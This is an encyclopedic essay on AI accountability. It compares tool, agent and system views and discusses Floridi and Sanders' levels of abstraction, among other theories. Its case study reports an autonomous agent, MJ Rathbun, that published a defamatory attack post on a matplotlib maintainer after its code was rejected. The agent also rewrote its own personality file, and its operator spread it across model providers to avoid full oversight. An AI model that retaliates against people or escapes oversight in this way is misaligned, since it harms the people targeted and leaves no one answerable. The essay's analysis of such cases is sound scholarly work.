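# At What Level of Description Should an AI System Be Held Accountable?

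## Accountability, levels of description and AI systems made of many parts

AI accountability is the area of ethics, law and public policy that deals with who must answer for what AI systems do. It covers both ordinary software, such as a program that scores loan applicants, and AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. When such a system does harm, people may describe the same event as a person misusing a product, a company selling a faulty one, an agent doing something wrong, or a whole arrangement of people, organisations, rules and software producing the harm. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of which parts and properties of a system to mention.

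The choice of level affects who receives the complaint, what an investigator examines and which safeguards people build afterwards. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, calls the level the unit of analysis, or level of abstraction, and illustrates it with credit scoring. An examiner can ask whether the score predicts default, whether it works properly when loan officers and applicants use it, or whether the lending market as a whole discriminates against groups that are already worse off. A score that predicts default accurately could still be unfair. Kroll adds that people tend to choose a level according to their training. Engineers look at the machine or its designers, while lawyers and policymakers look at the company or agency, and the two sides can argue at length without noticing that they are discussing different things.

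### What accountability is

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever may demand an account, such as a court, a regulator, an employer or a victim. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

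Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, add that this relationship normally begins after a principal has delegated a task to someone who acts on the principal's behalf. The principal and the forum may differ. A surgeon, for example, acts for a patient but answers to a medical board. They also say the scrutiny must come from outside, since someone accountable only to himself is not accountable at all. Bovens (2005), by contrast, lets God or conscience serve as the forum for a devout Christian. The stricter reading is more useful for harm done by AI, because the victim of a firm that answers only to its own principles has no outside body to turn to.

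People often confuse accountability with causation, moral responsibility, answerability and liability. An invented accident shows the differences. A haulage company's lorry loses its brakes and knocks down a garden wall. A corroded brake pipe caused the crash, but causing harm does not by itself make something accountable. The mechanic who signed the inspection sheet without looking under the lorry is morally responsible, which means that blame fits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most philosophers attach to moral responsibility: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of what might follow; and freedom to act otherwise. The driver knew nothing about the pipe and deserves no blame, but she is answerable, because the police may properly ask her what she did when the pedal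 went soft. The company is liable for the wall, which means it has a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty. If the law makes it pay whether or not anyone there was careless, the liability is strict. Finally, the company is accountable to the transport regulator, which can demand its maintenance records, judge them inadequate and take away its licence.

Answerability and accountability overlap most, and Novelli and colleagues base their account of accountability on answerability. The two still differ, because the driver owes only reasons, whereas the company faces a body with the power to judge and punish it. Accountability and moral responsibility are easier to separate. As Novelli and colleagues point out, strict liability makes people accountable for things that were not their fault, and a person can be morally responsible for something without being accountable to anyone in particular.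 Kroll argues, however, that whoever answers for a harm should either have caused it or be to blame for it. Without such a link, holding someone accountable becomes finding a scapegoat.

### Who can fill the actor's place

Novelli and colleagues break an accountability relation into seven questions: what for, about what, who, to whom, according to what, how, and what follows. In their example, a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans and answers to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, which relied on discriminatory data. The customer asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised.

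The "who" can be an individual, such as a designer or a data expert; a hierarchy, in which managers, supervisors and testers answer according to their roles; a corporation with its own legal identity; or a collective whose members all answer alike. The customer's complaint about the same loan refusal could therefore be directed at a data scientist, the head of lending or the bank. The article's list includes only people and bodies made up of people, not the AI system, although the article elsewhere describes accountability as a virtue that AI systems must acquire.

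There can also be more than one forum. Data subjects, shareholders, auditors and courts may all demand an account, each by its own criteria, which researchers call the problem of "many eyes". Handling this badly can leave a gap, where nobody is held accountable, or a surplus, where procedures pile up and help no one.

### Many hands

A better-known difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people each contributed a little to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Therac-25 as the classic case in computing. This computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors played a part, as did inadequate testing, a poor interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a weak response to the first accident reports. Any one of these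 failings might have been harmless without the others.

Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996 with its satellites at a direct cost of about $370 million. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software routine crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The backup failed too because it was running the same calculation. The routine served no purpose after lift-off. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers had each done their own part of the job, and many of them could have exposed the fault. The inquiry board spread responsibility across all these functions, and no individual was held accountable for the loss.

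Kroll notes that the European Space Agency was certainly responsible, and that blaming the development organisation as a whole changed engineering practice significantly. Responsibility was clear at the level of the agency, even though it was not at the level of the programmer. Courts do the same when they hold a corporation accountable and leave it to deal with its own staff. Organisations can also name a leader in advance who will answer for the whole project, whatever goes wrong inside it.

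### The parts of an AI agent

Many people contribute to a present-day AI agent, which itself has many parts. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model can act on the world only through the surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. This software sends the model its instructions and the record of the work so far, then reads the output. If the output is a request to run a command, the software runs it and sends the result back to the model. This loop continues until the task ends.

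An agent's tools are the things it can use in this way, such as a web browser, a code repository or a payment interface. A model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software saves notes in files and loads them later, and these files serve as the agent's memory. The software may also start sub-agents, which are further runs of the same model or a different one, each with narrower instructions. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass work to one another.

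One company trains the model, and another group often writes the surrounding software. The deployer puts the agent into service, and the operator configures it and gives it instructions. At a bank, for example, the bank itself would be the deployer and an employee would be the operator, while a hobbyist is usually both deployer and operator.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 a hobbyist agent caused a dispute that shows how these parts can interact. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He described the dispute in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib's maintainers had been struggling with a large volume of poor machine-written code, and they had adopted a rule that a human who understands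 the change must vouch for every contribution. OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent on a home computer, had come out two weeks before the dispute.

An account named crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement to the project. Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it was a response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had spent longer writing up that task than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the submission on Tuesday 10 February, citing the rule about human contributors (The Register, *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026).

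The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking Shambaugh by name. It had gone through his record of contributions and looked up personal information about him, and it mixed what it found with invented details. It attributed the rejection to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code, later posted an apology there, and kept submitting code to other projects. According to the second post on The Shamblog, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The maintainers had meanwhile concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

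Nobody claimed the agent for six days. The operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The Shamblog's fourth post sets out what the operator disclosed. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. Its standing instructions were to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator supervised it day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

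The operator also shared SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not stand down. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could also rewrite the file as it ran, and the operator could not say when some of the most combative lines were added.

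How much of this the agent did alone remains uncertain. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, set out the evidence on each side with some care. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The Shamblog's third post supports autonomy by showing that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can check the story, and the only activity logs come from the code-hosting site GitHub. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also pointed out that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had contained a great deal of human activity passing for AI behaviour.

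When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed to Shambaugh several quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, the reporter apologised by name, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh regarded this as accountability working, and it closely fits Bovens's definition, since a known actor faced a forum that could question it and suffered damage to its reputation. In the case of MJ Rathbun, by contrast, there was a forum, but for six days nobody came forward to answer to it. The operator then gave a partial explanation but avoided most of the consequences by remaining anonymous. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's identity but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

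### One event, three descriptions

On the tool view, AI is an artefact, and only people and organisations can be accountable for it. On this view, MJ Rathbun was a program that somebody set running with the power to publish, a belligerent personality file and instructions to reply without asking. The operator must therefore answer for what they told it to do, who was watching it, and why it ran for six more days. If the fault lay in the product, the makers of OpenClaw or of the models would also have to answer. Shambaugh mostly talks in these terms. He says whoever deployed the agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. He wants laws on operator liability and traceable ownership.

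The agent view holds that some AI systems can themselves be accountable, whether morally, functionally or legally. On this view, MJ Rathbun did the research, wrote the post, published it and apologised. For a while, it was also the only party anyone could address. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applied 20 diagnostic questions to the case and found that the agent was the only identifiable actor. An investigator at this level asks which model and which lines in the file produced the retaliation, and the remedies are to correct the agent, restrict it or shut it down. The agent's account posted a comment disputing that the operator was responsible. It argued that the operator gave guidance only after the incident, and that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little except add a note to the instructions. The Shamblog calls the comment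 confused because it also stated that the agent had deployed itself. The argument is also weak because an operator can switch the program off.

Under the system view, an investigation covers the whole arrangement of people, organisations, rules and software. OpenClaw's default personality file contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator barely supervised the agent, each model provider saw only a fragment of what happened, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account to join. Matplotlib had a sensible rule about human contributors but no way to reach the agent's operator. Each party therefore owes an account of its own part, and the remedies include duties for platforms, which Shambaugh also wants.

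How well each description fits depends on what happened. If the operator ordered the attack, the tool view covers nearly all of the case, and if a human was posing as an AI, there was no agent to describe. The choice is harder in the version Shambaugh thinks most likely, in which nobody asked for the post and the agent had rewritten part of the file. Record-keepers have had trouble with this version too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers. It names both the unknown person who set up the agent and MJ Rathbun as deployers, and also lists MJ Rathbun among the AI systems involved.

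### An invented payment system

MJ Rathbun was, as far as anyone knows, a single agent with a single operator, but companies can also build systems from several agents. In a simple invented example, a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. A planner agent reads the invoices and proposes payments. Two checker agents review each proposal, which passes if either approves it. A human employee then signs off the approved payments, 400 a day, before the money leaves the account.

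## The method of levels of abstraction

A supplier who deals with the invented payment system sees only the invoices it sends and the payments it receives. An engineer at the company can also read the planner's proposals and the checkers' verdicts. Both can describe the system accurately, but from different facts. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed the method of abstraction, a way to state such descriptions exactly before anyone argues about agency or blame.

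Floridi and Sanders were partly responding to disagreement over what an agent is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this disagreement to 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion covers systems that operate on their own, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings already complained that no definition was generally accepted. Floridi and Sanders thought that refining definitions further would not help, because people weren't specifying the level of abstraction at which a definition was supposed to apply.

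### Observables and levels

An observable is a variable that can hold only a declared kind of value, together with a statement of what it represents. For the supplier, "amount received" is an observable that holds a sum of money and represents a payment into the supplier's account. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The set is the interface through which an observer studies the system, and the analysis ignores everything outside it.

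Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, talks about running costs, market value and the price of spare parts. A listener cannot tell whether they mean a car, a motorcycle or an aeroplane, but each speaker has a definite set of observables. A buyer who wanted to know everything Anne and Ben know would work at a lower, more concrete level than either.

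The values of the observables at one moment make up the system's state, and a transition rule determines which states can come next. The choice of observables can affect whether a change seems to come from inside or outside the system. Someone who records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator pedal will see the car reach 60 miles an hour with no apparent outside cause.

### Three tests for an agent

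At a given level, a system is an agent if it passes three tests. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the transition rule, so that the system appears to learn how to behave from experience.

These tests are easier to pass than their names suggest. To be autonomous in this sense, an entity needs at least two states and the ability to move between them unprompted, but it does not need free will. A company passes all three tests because it deals with employees and other firms, makes changes of its own and revises its strategy. A rock fails them, at least when the observer has only thirty seconds of video. Over a much longer period, the observer would see erosion and have to call the rock interactive, though that alone would not make it an agent.

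### MENACE, the matchbox player

Adaptability is the hardest of the tests to apply. Floridi and Sanders explain it with the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine (MENACE), a matchbox machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE plays noughts and moves first. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

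After the game, that person adjusts each of the boxes used, at most five. If MENACE lost, they remove one bead for the move it made from each box. After a draw they double the number of beads for that move, and after a win they quadruple it. Suppose a box holds one red, one blue and one green bead, so the chance of picking blue is one in three. If MENACE plays blue and wins, the box will hold four blue beads out of six, and the chance rises to two in three. After enough games, MENACE can no longer pick a losing move.

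Someone who watches a single game sees the board before and after each move. MENACE responds to its opponent, and nothing visible determines which move it will choose, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game cannot show that its rule for choosing moves has changed, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the results improve and can infer that the rule is changing, so at this level MENACE is also adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions finds that the rule has always been to draw a bead at random and then adjust the boxes. Only the number of beads has changed, and the beads are part of the machine's state, so at this level MENACE is again not adaptable.

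Floridi and Sanders accept the implication for modern software that a user who cannot see a program's code may properly treat it as an agent if it learns, while a programmer who reads the code may not. This is awkward because a vendor could turn a product into an agent for its customers by keeping the code secret. The adaptability rule is also less firm than the MENACE example suggests. Floridi and Sanders allow that a system may be adaptable if it stores its transition rules in its own state, where the observer can see them, and one could describe MENACE's beads that way.

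### A language-model agent at three levels

The tests give similarly unstable results for a present-day AI agent. Suppose a woman uses one to run her calendar. In March she tells it never to book a meeting before ten, and it follows this instruction in every later session. It also goes through her inbox each night without a new request.

Her observables are the messages she exchanges with the agent, the meetings it books and what it turns out to remember. The agent is interactive because it answers her, and autonomous because it acts overnight. It is also adaptable, because one conversation in March changed how it handled requests in April.

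The developer can see the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the file of saved notes, and the full text that goes into the model each time. The weights are the same in April as they were in February. The surrounding software has only added a line about ten o'clock to the text, and the model processes the longer text by the same rule as before. The note works like a bead in a matchbox. The agent is still interactive, and still autonomous if the developer counts the timer that starts the nightly run as part of it, but it is no longer adaptable.

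The company that trains the model sees a series of versions over several months, along with the conversations and user ratings it uses for retraining. The September version responds differently from the March version to the same text, partly because of how users reacted in between. At this level, the rule has changed in response to experience. The system that adapted consists of the model the woman talks to and the training process, which includes the staff who choose the data and approve each release.

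| Observer | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Messages, bookings, signs of memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Fixed weights, saved notes, full input text | Yes | Yes, if the timer is part of the agent | No |
| Company, over months | Successive versions, training data, user ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the model and its training process together |

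If the agent starts booking meetings at eight, the user, going by her description of it, would correct it in a message. The developer would check whether the note was no longer in the text, and the company would check whether the latest round of training had made the model worse at following notes. All three could be looking at the same fault, but only the developer and the company can find its cause.

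### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two hospital carers, H and W, who both monitor a patient, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software, but an observer who sees only how they perform on the three tests cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if one is a moral agent, so is the other.

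They then judge an agent's conduct with a threshold function, which calculates a value from the observables. People choose a limit for this value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and morally evil if any action takes it outside. For a program that filters email, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that tracks patients' health, it could be the distance between their actual and desired well-being.

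The payment system could also have a threshold function that counts the wrong payments among the day's 400, with a tolerance of two. Three mistaken payments of £5 each would exceed the tolerance, while a single mistaken payment of £40,000 would not. Whoever chose the observables is at fault for leaving out the size of the payment.

People choose the observables, the function and the tolerance, and most of the ethical judgement lies in those choices. Floridi and Sanders say that the tolerance comes from human ethical judgement, and that thresholds for human conduct are usually only partly quantifiable. For software, the result looks more like a quality standard than a moral theory, and it is odd to call an email filter evil because it performed badly for a week. Still, an engineer can check whether software meets a quality standard more easily than whether it follows a general instruction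 to behave well.

### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders argue that finding the source of a wrong is a separate task from deciding whether that source deserves blame. This is their answer to the objection that software cannot be a moral agent because nobody can sensibly blame it. They agree that praising or blaming software would be ridiculous, but other agents can also be sources of good or harm without being responsible for it. Parents correct small children who are too young to be responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although for the dog it is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but did so anyway, which made him the source of an evil for which he was not morally responsible.

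Floridi and Sanders call any agent that causes good or evil accountable for it. Moral responsibility also requires the right intentions, which an observer cannot reliably detect from outside. This use of "accountable" is much weaker than Bovens's, which requires an actor who can answer to a forum. A rescue dog is accountable in the weaker sense, even though it cannot explain anything to anyone. A better name for this sense is causal accountability, meaning that something is the source of an action that others can judge and correct. It requires slightly more than causation, since the corroded brake pipe on the haulage company's lorry would fail the three tests. But it gives no reason to think that software could answer to a regulator in the company's place.

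Floridi and Sanders also propose ways to censure software, modelled on what societies do to people who break the rules. The mildest is to monitor and modify the program. The next is to move it to a disconnected part of the network, and the most severe is to delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus programs already offer much the same choices when they find an infected file. These measures prevent further harm without punishing the program.

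The advantage is that people can act before they have found a culprit, which helps when the software has many contributors. During the six days when nobody claimed MJ Rathbun, GitHub could have suspended its account without knowing who ran it. Modifying the agent would have been harder, since that required access to the operator's machine. What deleting it would involve depends on how one counts AI agents, because erasing one agent's files leaves the same model running for everyone else.

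The danger is that the inquiry might end there. Floridi and Sanders see a benefit in letting people stop searching endlessly for a responsible individual, though Floridi later proposed a separate scheme for distributing responsibility among everyone involved. In the calendar example, disconnecting the agent would stop the eight o'clock meetings but would not reveal that a new round of training had caused them, and other customers would still have the faulty version.

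### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used levels of abstraction to argue that the designer should not be ignored. They asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. To answer this, they compared the user's view of an agent with the designer's, and imagined that a table controls what the agent does.

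Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that if the agent cannot modify the table, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify the whole table, has a form of learning and intentionality, and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. MJ Rathbun fell between these cases, because it could rewrite its personality file but not the weights of the models it used. OpenClaw's developers chose to let it rewrite the file, and the operator left that ability in place.

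Other critics question whether "moral agent" is the right category. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, credit the 2004 paper with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for people, though their title suggests that they oppose calling such systems moral agents. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network that have moral implications without being moral agents. This term would cover the calendar agent at all three levels, including the developer's, where the agent fails the test of adaptability. But it would also cover a speed bump, so it does not distinguish things that learn from things that do not.

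### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

If agency depends on the level of abstraction, it may seem that anyone can make anything an agent by choosing a suitable level. Floridi and Sanders give this objection some support with their example of SmartPaint, whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. An observer who records only those properties will find the paint autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records the vibrations, the paint meets all three criteria and counts as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, it no longer does. The chapter *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticizes the whole approach, including its use of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and its treatment of a moral agent as simply a system seen at a particular level.

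One answer is that most things don't count as agents at any level. No reasonable set of observables would make the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall an agent. Levels can also be compared, since some are more informative than others, explain more or fit the data better. Finally, people choose a level for a purpose, and others can criticise the choice if it doesn't serve that purpose. The calendar user's level is good for deciding how to word a request but bad for deciding who should pay for a missed flight, because it leaves out the developer's instructions and the company's tests.

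This answers the objection that any level is as good as any other, but it does not settle whose purpose should count when purposes conflict. A vendor facing a claim for damages may prefer a description in which the software learned its faulty behavior from the customer, and that description could be accurate but incomplete. It makes more sense for the forum to choose the level, since an actor who chooses it can leave out whatever is embarrassing. A regulator that can demand the code and training records has no reason to limit itself to what a user can observe.

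### Formal work on agency and the observer

Several later writers reached similar conclusions through different arguments. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a way of describing events that leaves out some of the physical links between them. A physicist who says "if we compress a gas, its temperature rises" leaves out what caused the compression. Likewise, the tournament observer calls MENACE an agent as long as the link between its beads and its moves is hidden.

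Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. They describe a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Any system can be described both ways, but one description may work much better. It is easier to predict a falling stone from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground. For AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that proposes moves, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of all its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

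Starting from even odds, their formula is:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions together assign to it. The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

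The result depends on which descriptions the observer chooses to consider, but once those are fixed, the evidence can still be overwhelming. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. If they had included "keep going in circles" as a fifth, the circling triangle could have looked much more like an agent.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might count as an agent trying to stop the water. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

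Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. If the mouse changes direction, it is responding to the consequences of its actions. They show how, under certain assumptions, such experiments can reveal which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals.

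By this test, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would work as before and make the room too cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar claim about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training stops, the learned policy is generally not an agent, but the policy and the training process together are. This matches the difference between the developer's and the company's views of the calendar agent.

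Language models are harder to classify because people can tell them about a change in words. Suppose the calendar agent learns from a message that the "delete" button now only archives a meeting. It may well start using the button differently, although its weights have not changed. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because humans adapt in this way when someone informs them. Whether the calendar agent also qualifies as an agent depends on whether the observer treats the message as another input to a fixed rule or as news of a change to which the system adapts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. They advise choosing variables that matter to the people concerned and that an experimenter can clearly measure and change.

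Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a prior choice to decide whether a system has each of these properties, and they call the four choices a reference frame. An observer may or may not include a stick within the boundary of the person using it. Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causes the observer models. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. An observer could count any change in output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces the output, and the user and the developer of the calendar agent disagree about this choice.

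Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof. They describe the choices in a frame as arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. That would suit someone who wants to know what the calendar agent will do tomorrow, but it could mislead someone investigating harm, because the description that best predicts what an agent will do next may leave out the person who could have stopped it.

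## The case for treating AI as a tool

Supporters of the tool view argue that an accountable party must be able to give reasons for its conduct and must have something to lose if the body judging it rejects those reasons. They think software meets neither condition, and that blaming it therefore protects the people who do. Philosophers were already making this argument about ordinary computer programs in the 1990s.

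### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as organisations handed more of their work to computers. She thought that people whose faulty actions cause harm should step forward and answer for it, but feared that in a computerised society nobody would, sometimes because they did not know who was at fault and sometimes because they preferred to avoid the question. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, uses her four barriers to accountability to analyse machine learning.

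One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, which the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 failures illustrate. Machine learning makes it worse because developers often start from a model that another company trained and that many other people helped make.

Nissenbaum identified "bugs" as another barrier to accountability. Programmers tend to describe errors as a natural hazard of their work, and people rarely blame anyone for natural hazards. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can call the mistake a bug or, if nobody accepts that, say the model is performing as specified, since everyone expected it to get 6% of cases wrong. Both explanations leave out the people who decided that 94% accuracy was good enough.

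People also use the computer as a scapegoat when it has taken over a job from a responsible human and the job goes badly. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the injury, but it did not intend anything.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of service. They may also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to inspect the software.

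Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies build and sell software, not to anything essential to software. They describe tracing harm through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem. The tool view needs something like this to be true, because if some harms cannot be traced to anyone's fault, the view may leave a gap in responsibility, as its critics allege.

### Moral entities but not moral agents

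The comparison with a bullet works only if a computer resembles the bullet more than the person who fired it. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) tests this against a standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions. The agent must have beliefs, desires and an intention to act; it must behave outwardly; its internal state must cause that behaviour; the behaviour must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed.

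Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, a program that switches off a life-support machine produces an outward event from an internal state and harms a patient. But she argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would lack the intention to act, which comes from an agent's freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both see a gun within reach, but only John picks it up and shoots her. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, and he was free not to.

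Johnson's appeal to freedom is the weaker part of her case. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that some computers may also be non-deterministic, but replies that nobody can know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike in the way that matters morally. That justifies caution about calling computers moral agents, but not her conclusion that they can never be moral agents. Philosophers who think people can be responsible even if their choices are fully determined would also reject her requirement that moral agents be non-deterministic.

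Johnson's argument about design and use is stronger because it does not depend on a theory of freedom. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a war. Nobody chose to kill that child, and nobody was operating the mine. She thinks it would still be a mistake to treat the mine like a falling rock, because a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers put it in that field.

Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns which methods work best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user may know exactly how it breaks in. She argues that this makes no difference, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn. The designer and the user have taken a risk with consequences they could not foresee. On this reasoning, the people who release an AI system bear more responsibility if it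 is unpredictable.

Johnson also disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about levels of abstraction. They allow an observer to study a program's behaviour without considering the people behind it. She says any level that separates a machine from its designers and users is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. This would rule out the tournament observer's view of MENACE, at least for moral purposes, however well the observer could use it to predict the next move.

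Johnson does not think that calling AI a tool makes it morally neutral. Designers build purposes into a machine, and the machine remains able to carry them out whenever someone uses it. She therefore calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents, and thinks the designer, the machine and the user should all be open to moral evaluation. This brings her close to the system view. She fears that people who think of computers as independent agents will also think that technology develops by its own logic, and will stop asking who designed it and whether its designers could have done better.

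### Why a penalty needs a person

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson bases her argument more on what courts can do to machines than on what machines are. When a correspondent asked how to make "synthetic persons" legally accountable, she replied in a blog post, *How do we hold AI itself accountable* (Bryson, 2018), that nobody can. In her view, the law keeps order mainly by deterring people, and no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system. A programmer can easily write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but cannot give it a human's dread of losing social status and years of a short life.

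Courts fine companies, which cannot feel dread either, but Bryson argues that this works only as long as the people who really control a company suffer when it does wrong. She would likewise have whoever chooses to let an AI system operate autonomously pay the fine or go to prison if it breaks the law. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars worry that legal status for AI could shield human actors from accountability.

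Bryson thinks it is easier to hold people accountable for what they do with AI than for what they do inside an ordinary organisation, because developers can document how they built and trained a system and log its inputs and decisions. Investigators would use these records as evidence, as they do a company's accounts, and a human executive would answer for what the records showed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bryson assumes that people may well be able to build machines with the capacities of a moral agent but sees no coherent reason to do so, and she defines a moral agent as anything that a society deems responsible for its actions. For her, then, the tool view is a policy that people can choose and defend, which makes it less vulnerable than Johnson's version to improvements in AI.

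Those improvements weaken the claim that software cannot give reasons. A language model will produce a fluent explanation of its conduct when asked, and the agent MJ Rathbun even published an apology. But a forum must also be able to check an explanation and penalize the speaker if it is false. MJ Rathbun lost nothing by apologizing. Deleting an agent would protect its future victims, as Floridi and Sanders suggest, but the deletion could deter only people who would lose something by it.

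### Duties for people

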